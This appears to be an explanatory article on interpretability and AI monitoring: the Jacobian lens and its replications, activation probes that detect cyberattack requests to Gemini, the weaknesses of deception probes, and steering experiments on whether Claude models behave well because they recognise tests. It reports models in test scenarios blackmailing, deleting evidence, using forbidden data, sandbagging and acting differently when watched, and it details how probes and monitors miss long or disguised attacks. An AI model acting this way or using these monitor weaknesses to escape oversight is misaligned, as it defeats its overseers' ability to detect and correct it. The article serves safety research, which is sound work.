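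Each token has a lens vector, the direction that raises the token's score most on average. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these vectors. It typically involves about 25 vectors at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues test what the lens shows by measuring how much of each of two lens vectors an activation contains, then swapping the two amounts. They leave everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "Spanish" and none of "French" becomes one with 3 units of "French" and none of "Spanish".

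Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which a model read a Spanish passage and its internal representation of Spanish was replaced with that of French. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

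The swap could have produced the first answer just by making "French" a more likely output, but that does not easily explain "Victor Hugo". The unchanged continuation suggests that the model has another representation of the language that the swap did not affect.

The published examples worked better than the average trial. In one test, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" before asking about the capital, the language and the continent, and the answers changed to match. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, reports that a larger set of swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

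Gurnee and colleagues also removed the most active lens vectors throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model. Stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, could also damage coherence, so the separation isn't complete. Multi-step tasks may also be more fragile under any damage. I therefore find the language swap more convincing, because the same edit changed some uses of a fact and left another unchanged.

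The same method can show what post-training changes. Anthropic reports that the J-space already exists in the pretrained model but its contents differ. When a user mentioned taking a dose of medication that they didn't realize was dangerous, words such as "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's lens while it was still processing the message, but in the pretrained model's lens only once it began to write a reply. A representation can therefore persist through post-training while the point at which the model uses it changes.

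### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the last response, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They worked from an advance draft of the paper and used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For most of the experiments, they averaged the Jacobians over 25 prompts of 128 tokens each.

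| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Comparing layers to find a distinct middle band | Similar pattern, less clean |
| Concepts in multilingual text | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
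| Facts that require two steps | Swaps had some effect, but did not isolate the middle step |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

To complete a two-step fact such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Or it might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first working out "France". The vectors for "France" and "Paris" would then be related, and swapping "France" would change the answer simply because it also changes "Paris".

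In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against this alternative. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model.

Nanda concludes that he replicated the core claims. That seems fair for the claim that the lens finds concepts the model can report. It seems a little generous for the claim that the model reasons with those concepts, since the arithmetic experiment failed and the experiment on two-step facts could not rule out the simpler explanation. His confidence in the reasoning claim rests largely on Anthropic's own experiments, several of which he could not explain any other way.

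He also suspects that some of the original paper's finer claims about the structure of the J-space have other explanations or will not hold in other models, and he takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. He expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives, and would use it more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them. He is wary of experiments that change a concept and then let the model write at length, because the edit may mainly affect which words the model writes, and those words then influence everything that follows.

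A readout depends on the model's vocabulary because the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and the team found that on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". Steering against these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun, although ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls the result preliminary. A model with an English-based vocabulary might represent the same concept but have no token for it, so two models with similar representations could give different readouts.

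The method needs little enough compute for others to try it on large models. Nanda's team applied it to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight GPUs with only four prompts. The results looked reasonable, but the team did not check them closely.

### Later work on open models

*J-Space* applies the lens to a much smaller model, the pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed in layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. This result reproduces, for one prompt, the kind of readout that Anthropic reported.

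*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the lens vectors of language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, and that the agreement extends to video models. Each lens vector already has a word attached, so researchers do not have to guess which vectors correspond. But the agreement is geometric, so two models could arrange the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" in the same way relative to other words and still differ in which tasks depend on those vectors.

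### What outsiders can check about Claude

The replications show that the Jacobian lens works on models with other training data and vocabularies, and that researchers can apply it without Anthropic's help. They also make it less likely that the original readouts came from a programming error or some peculiarity of Claude. If the swaps worked on many unrelated models, it would be rather surprising if they failed on Sonnet 4.5.

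An experiment on Qwen can support a claim about Claude only by analogy. It cannot confirm that 76 of 192 swaps succeeded in Claude, or that removing the J-space ruined Claude's multi-step reasoning. Failures on Qwen are equally inconclusive, because Claude may plan rhymes in its J-space even if Qwen does not. Outsiders also cannot fit a map from Qwen to Claude to see whether the directions correspond, because they would need Claude's activations on the same texts.

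Anthropic has released code for the method, and the website Neuronpedia demonstrates it on open-weight models. Readers can also browse recorded readouts from Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that Anthropic selected. These resources do not let them read Claude's activations on new prompts or repeat a swap on it.

Commitments made in September 2026 may provide another way to check. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. But an evaluator inside a company might still see only a model's text. To check the Spanish swap on Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator would need permission to read and change activations on prompts they chose. For other researchers to learn the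 result, the evaluator would also need to be free to publish it, even if the swap failed.

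## Do probes built on test prompts work on real user traffic?

A developer can monitor its own model's activations on every request to detect misuse. A probe scores the activations while the model processes the request, and the developer can step in if the score suggests misuse. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Having an equally capable second model check every request could double the cost of the service.

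A developer has to train a probe on examples it has collected, but users will send other prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since added to user-facing versions of Gemini. Cyberattack requests are hard to classify because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one.

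### From token scores to one score

A request has many tokens, and the probe has to turn their activations into a single score. Let xⱼ be the activation at token j, from a layer halfway through the model, in a request of n tokens. The simplest probe scores each token with a learned direction w and takes the average:

mean = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

The other three probes first pass each activation through a small network, yⱼ = MLP(xⱼ). The attention probe then takes a weighted average, in which it learns both the scores and the weights:

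attention = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

Here v · yⱼ is the token's score, and q determines how much the token counts. The maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, keeps only the highest score:

maximum = maxⱼ (v · yⱼ)

The rolling probe is a compromise. It takes the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest of these averages:

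rolling = maxₜ [ Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ ], with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t

These formulas show a single "head", meaning one pair of v and q. The probes in the study typically had ten or twenty heads and added up their results. If the final score is above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

### Real and synthetic inputs

Kramár and colleagues left some types of input out of training to test whether the probes would still work on them. They chose the alarm threshold on a separate set of prompts, which contained only two of the nine types.

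| Input | Origin | Used in training | Used to set the threshold | Used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Largely real traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short security questions | Selected by experts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless long requests | Real coding requests in synthetic long prompts | No | No | Yes |
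| Short attacks | Selected by experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | Synthetic | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks, altered | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Short attacks, rewritten by Gemini | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary requests differed between training and testing. The training traffic came from one Google product and the test traffic from another, and the test set contained only coding requests.

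To build the long prompts, the researchers had Gemini reproduce code repositories related to a request, then placed the request before or after the code or, for some attacks, just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The researchers removed 1,711 long attacks because their requests also appeared in the training data, which left 436.

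We can therefore learn something about real traffic from the false-alarm rate on short requests, but less from the detection rates, because the study's description doesn't indicate that any of the attacks came from users.

### Why long inputs defeat an average

Suppose a request contains 100,000 tokens, of which 20 ask for something harmful. The harmful tokens score +10 and all the others −1. The mean probe gives

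(20 × 10 − 99,980 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0

which is almost exactly what it would give if the harmful passage were absent. The maximum is +10. If the same 20 tokens appeared in a request of only 100 tokens, the mean would be +1.2, so a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones even though it scores every token correctly.

Learned weights help only up to a certain request length. Suppose the attention probe gives each harmful token about 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then have 97% of the weight in the short request, for a score of about +9.7, but only 3% in the long request, for a score of about −0.7. The probe could compensate with far more extreme weights, but it doesn't need them to fit short training prompts.

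The results followed this pattern. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to read each request and classify it.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long requests | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% |
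| Attention, with long inputs in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% |
| Rolling (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 20.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 13.51% |

On short attacks, the attention and rolling probes are almost equally good. A developer who tested only on those would have had little reason to prefer the rolling probe, and might have deployed the attention probe, which missed seven in eight long attacks. More conventional benchmarks would not have helped, because the attention probe was at or near the top when Kramár and colleagues compared the designs on public datasets. That comparison used an open-weight model, with training and test data from the same distribution.

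The maximum probe has the opposite weakness, because a single high-scoring token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a request of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. This calculation treats tokens as independent, which they aren't, but the risk still grows with length. The 20-head version raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long requests, and a probe trained with attention but run with maxima did so on 44%. The rolling probe is less sensitive to a single odd token because it averages over the token's neighbours.

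Training on long inputs also worked, and did slightly better than the rolling probe, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for requests of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the hardware's memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. A large company could probably afford this once. It would be a greater burden for researchers who want to compare many designs or have to train a new probe for every new model.

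Kramár and colleagues generated and tested about 2,500 probes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final design also relied on maxima and performed about as well overall as the rolling probe. But the search used results on some long prompts as feedback, so this design's success is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short inputs to long ones.

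The rolling probe provides better evidence, but the researchers designed it knowing that long inputs were the problem, and they selected it after seeing the test results. The test also suits it, because each long attack is one compact request surrounded by unrelated code. In the conversations that became harmful gradually, the rolling probe missed 26% of attacks, about twice as many as Flash. All the classifiers also remained weak against adversarial prompts.

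### Comparison with a language model

The paper states that its best probe outperforms all the language models tested, but in its main results table, the best rolling variant trained only on short inputs has a higher weighted error (2.50%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) or Flash (2.04%). This figure combines all the error rates. The discrepancy may come from an earlier weighting, described in an appendix, in which missed attacks counted for a fifth as much. Under that weighting, the selected rolling probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

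The ranking therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters relative to a false alarm, which is a policy decision. The differences between the best probes could also be due to chance. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the rolling probe beat the AlphaEvolve design about half the time. The results indicate that a good probe performs nearly as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

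### High-stakes conversations

In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, such as a user asking for investment advice. Their training examples were synthetic, but one test set consisted of recorded conversations between people and an assistant, which GPT-4o had labelled. Their attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

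Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained similar probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their attention probe scored 0.996 on held-out synthetic examples but 0.755 on the recorded conversations, and none of their five probes scored above 0.774 there. They think their smaller model is the most plausible reason for the gap between their results and McKenzie's. Model size probably explains only part of that gap, since they also report that McKenzie's own probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and only slightly higher, 0.916, on one with 70 billion.

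### A hundred attacks in a million requests

A false-alarm rate of 1.23% sounds low, but what it means in practice depends on how rare attacks are. Assume that 100 of every million requests are attacks, and that the rolling probe's error rates on long inputs apply to all of them:

attacks detected: 100 × (1 − 0.0303) ≈ 97

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0123 ≈ 12,300

On shorter requests, which make up most traffic, the probe raised false alarms 0.7% of the time and missed 8.58% of attacks. If a million such requests included 100 attacks, the probe would detect about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of the alarms would be real. If the developer blocked every request that triggered an alarm, it would mostly block programmers with legitimate requests.

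For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need 30,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm, because if a probe raises no false alarms on N harmless requests, its true rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 ordinary short requests in their test set, but only 812 harmless long ones. A rate of 1.23% on 812 requests is ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.3%.

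AUROC can hide this problem because it covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the falsifying agents' runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. A developer with a hundred attacks in a million requests would need a far stricter threshold than either.

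### Adding a language model

A developer can reduce the false alarms by sending doubtful requests to a language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request.
- If the score is between them, a language model reads the request and decides.

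Combining the probe with a language model works well because the probe takes little enough compute to run on every request, while the language model handles unfamiliar inputs better and is needed for only a small share of requests. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combination of this kind can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers chose the thresholds that did best on the test data, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

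Suppose, in a simpler arrangement, that Flash checks every alarm from the rolling probe and makes errors at the rates in the table, independently of the probe. It would confirm about 91 of the 97 attacks that the probe detected out of the hundred, and wrongly confirm about 86 of the 12,300 false alarms. Roughly half of the confirmed alarms would then be real, and Flash would have read just over 1% of the traffic. In practice, requests that confuse the probe are probably also harder for Flash, so the improvement would be smaller.

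Kramár and colleagues report error rates on test sets but none from the deployed system. We know such a probe is good enough for Google to use, but not how many real attacks it catches. Google could estimate the probe's false alarms by having people review a sample of flagged requests. To estimate missed attacks, it would also have to review requests that passed. With one attack in 10,000 requests, reviewers would have to read a great many to find even a few missed attacks.

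### Probes for deception

A cybersecurity expert can usually label a request by reading it. Many researchers want a probe that detects whether the model itself is being deceptive, which is much harder to label.

The best-known attempt is a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of conversations. The assistant makes the same true statement in both, but one system prompt calls for honesty and the other for deception. The probe uses only the activations on the statement, so any difference must come from the instruction. On a separate set of role-playing scenarios, in which a character has a reason to lie, the main probe had an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers also tested probes on a simulated stock trader that conceals insider trading, and on models that deliberately underperform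 in safety tests.

Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated this work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the published code that sets the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1% of the comparison texts. After the correction, it caught 73.2%. The mistake would not have affected the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

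How well these probes work also varies by model and by kind of deception. Cooney and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues in which similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the role-playing scenarios detected deliberate underperformance with an AUROC of only 0.606.

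### The shortage of reliable labels

A low score like this could mean that the probe fails to recognise deception, or that the test examples aren't really deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often cannot tell which. (Chughtai also worked on the Apollo and Gemini probes.) The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example confidently, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

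Some false statements are more like reflexes than planned lies. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a response to the name, and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Its activations might have little in common with those of a model that plans its lies.

Other examples may be fiction rather than deception. In the insider-trading test, the prompt gives the model an elaborate story in which it is a trading bot called Alpha. When Alpha lies to its manager, the model may be deceiving someone, or it may be writing the part the user seems to want. Researchers often use such stories because chat models rarely deceive anyone by default.

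A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie. A researcher who labels the statement a lie would count a good detector as wrong for not flagging it.

Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around the problem. For example, researchers could label as deceptive only the cases in which the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but any deception that the model doesn't write down would count as honest, so the test could not distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of talk about deception. Researchers could instead look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose,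 but they would still have to establish what it knows. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones, but they do not claim that the probes will fail.

Cooney and colleagues addressed part of the challenge by training 13 models to have a belief and deny it, then checking that they held it. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings and explains in its written reasoning that it does so because of the user's gender. When asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

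On models prompted to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, a probe like Apollo's and an older method that uses output probabilities fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied, reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

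This is good evidence that a probe trained on instructed lies can miss lies that a model has learned in training. But these lies were planted and, as with other planted behaviours, those that arise in ordinary training might look different. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their test is also partly circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only models whose beliefs can be detected in some way.

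### Present in the activations, or used by the model

The success of the Gemini probes is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash encodes information that distinguishes attacks from harmless requests. It doesn't show that this information affects whether Flash helps with a request, and Kramár and colleagues report no interventions that would test this. Their better probes also include a small network, so some of the processing that identifies an attack may happen in the probe rather than in Flash.

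In its main test, *AgentDecept* used a probe to detect deception by Gemini agents. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a record of what the agents had done. GLM had no part in the agents' decisions, so the information in its activations cannot have caused the deception, however well the probe performs.

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a behaviour may be a poor one for changing it. For deception and high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression, which learns the boundary between two classes, gave the best detector on new kinds of data, but the difference between the classes' average activations worked better for steering. For flattery, roughly the reverse was true. The best layers could also differ. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering had the most effect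 at layers 6 to 10. Most of this steering changed how the model judged a transcript when asked about it, but had little effect on what it wrote.

A probe used as an alarm doesn't need causal evidence if its error rates hold up on real traffic. A developer needs stronger evidence to cite the fact that a deception probe hasn't fired as evidence that a model isn't scheming. They need reliably labelled examples of that kind of deception to show that the probe would have detected it, and they would have to change the activations to show that the model uses what the probe reads.

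## How do developers test whether a model recognises an evaluation?

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by putting it in invented situations and recording what it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If the model behaves well only because it recognises that the situation is fake, we learn little about what it would do in a real one.

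Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested, and Anthropic has observed that they rarely do anything harmful afterwards. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported the same pattern in 2025 and gave evidence that the awareness itself made OpenAI's models less likely to act covertly.

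A developer could discard every trial in which the model mentions a test and score only the rest. Anthropic objects in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report it published with that model, that this works only if the model always says when it suspects a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model had often written that it was in a test and, because the scenarios were so similar, had probably recognised the others as tests without writing so.

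### Subtracting a direction for being tested

To find out whether unspoken awareness affects behaviour, developers try to reduce it while the model runs. They first need a direction for it, which they can get from two contrasting prompts. One of Anthropic's pairs is "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". The researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtract:

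v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

Much of what the prompts have in common cancels out. The researchers then give the model a test scenario and subtract αv from its activations at every token to steer it away from v. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

Subtracting a fixed amount of v differs from ablation, which would remove whatever the activation contains along v. Suppose one activation extends 3 units along v and another 0. Subtracting 2 units leaves them at 1 and −2, so the second now points towards "this is an ordinary conversation". The experiment therefore shows what the model does when researchers push it towards treating a scenario as real, which may differ from what it would do if it had never represented the scenario as a possible test.

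In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue the model had learned to associate with tests. The researchers had taken the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not simply encode the habit. They also knew how the model should behave in deployment, so they could check that steering recovered that behaviour. Nobody has such a reference for a model that learned to recognise evaluations during ordinary training.

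### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic turned to this method after comparing Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its post-training. The researchers trained an SAE on the snapshot and looked for features that were more active in the final model. On scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour, these included features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the increase there could not come from suspicions the model had already written down.

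They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, by changing the score of each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

With α = 1, if Sonnet 4.5 scores a token 2 points higher than Sonnet 4 does, the token gains another 2 points. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 is sometimes close to making such a remark even when it doesn't make one.

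The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising evaluations when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the ability was present near the start of post-training and that further training made it more prominent.

Anthropic used fourteen directions in the steering experiments. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts. In a typical scenario, the model works for a company and has been sharing its techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

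| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team later summarised the change as a rise from 0% to roughly 8%, which is accurate only for the most effective directions on the synthetic temptations. Most other directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or none, and the effect was smaller or absent on the other two tests. With one answer to each of 100 prompts, eight misaligned answers are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of fourteen results tends to overstate the rate. The difference between 8% and Sonnet 4's 11%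 could easily be due to chance.

Steering along ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions and caused a smaller reduction in mentions of testing. This is good evidence that disturbance alone does not explain the effect, at least for the SAE directions, which had the same length as the random ones. The directions from contrasting prompts varied in length, so the control is less exact for them.

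The directions may represent more than awareness of being tested. Anthropic accepts that they might combine this awareness with something ethical, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour. I am less sure this holds for "fake or suspicious content", which raises the scores of words such as "fraud". Subtracting it could make a model less likely to detect wrongdoing, even when it treats the situation as real.

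This feature was one of the most effective in a second experiment, in which an AI auditor held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5. In one conversation, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". The unsteered model refused to train on the data, but with the feature subtracted, it acknowledged that using the data violated the policy and used it anyway. In most of the new misbehaviour in these conversations, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing hidden goals.

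In the maintenance-window scenario, the unsteered model never mentioned a test, but subtracting the "testing" direction made it delete the files. One would expect such a case if unspoken awareness of being tested affects behaviour. But the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

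The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody steers the model. They used the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few other answers were left, and sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished the misaligned ones only slightly better than chance, so the features explain only a small part of the natural variation in behaviour.

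Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, could not rule out that the low deception rates in its tests were partly due to this awareness, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025).

### Changes in later system cards

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with different directions, strengths and controls.

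| Model | Directions subtracted | Strength | Control | Misaligned behaviour in automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Ten SAE features, four contrasts | Tuned by hand | Random SAE features | Rose with several directions |
| Opus 4.5 | Four contrasts, several SAE features | 0.25, middle layer | Random SAE features | Rose modestly, and less with controls |
| Opus 4.6 | Four contrasts | 0.1, every layer | Contrasts unrelated to testing | Rose moderately with one direction |
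| Mythos Preview (early version) | Three new contrasts | 0.1, every layer | Contrasts unrelated to testing | Rose moderately with all three |

The strengths are multiples of the average length of an activation in the middle layer. The residual stream carries each change forward to later layers, so a strength of 0.1 at every layer may well add up to a larger change than 0.25 at one layer.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also changed the training, removing scenarios that resembled its tests but adding nothing to discourage evaluation awareness directly (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025). The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot brought up testing on its own less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the rate was about as high as before. Anthropic suspects that it had taught the model to consider why a user might send a particular prompt, and testing is one possible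 reason.

Steering had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic infers that awareness is less prominent in the newer model. That is plausible, but the steering directions and tests had also changed. On tests of deception and flattery, some of the awareness directions made the model behave better, and random directions sometimes changed the scores just as much.

Anthropic also used steering to test for deliberate underperformance. If Opus 4.5 were deliberately underperforming on biology evaluations, subtracting the awareness directions should raise its score on questions with known answers. The scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that neither model was deliberately underperforming, because steering could also have damaged performance enough to cancel out a small gain.

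For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its control directions from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls are a fairer comparison for directions made from prompts than random SAE features, because the researchers construct both sets of directions in the same way.

### Two explanations for the rise in misuse

In Opus 4.6, the direction from the "testing" and "conversation" prompts mainly increased cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives two possible explanations. The tests may understate how often the model would assist with misuse in realistic conditions. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request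 is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the tests would be about right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be so difficult to find out which explanation is right. A developer could take real misuse attempts from its traffic, match them with test prompts that ask for similar things, and compare how often the unsteered model refuses each. If the refusal rates are the same, the tests do not understate the problem. The developer could also check whether the direction is active on the real attempts, as it should be if the model uses it to recognise misuse. More steering on test scenarios would not help, because both explanations predict that subtracting the direction makes the model cooperate more.

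It is also unclear how much awareness the steering removed. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness in the blackmail test. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the model as aware if the oracle's output for any of them suggested awareness. By this measure, the unsteered model was aware very often. Steering almost eliminated written mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate remained fairly high.

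The absolute rate is hard to interpret because a single token is enough for an answer to count as aware. If the oracle wrongly indicated awareness on 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of answers would count as aware. The reduction is more informative than the rate, because Anthropic applied the same rule with and without steering. But if much of the awareness remained after steering, the steered model's good behaviour in the blackmail test is weak evidence of how a model that didn't recognise the test would behave.

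### Comparing tests with real use

Anthropic defines the terms more carefully for Claude Mythos Preview. Awareness is verbalised if the model's answer or written reasoning mentions an evaluation, and latent if an analysis of its activations suggests that the model represents its situation as an evaluation. Unverbalised awareness is latent awareness that is not verbalised.

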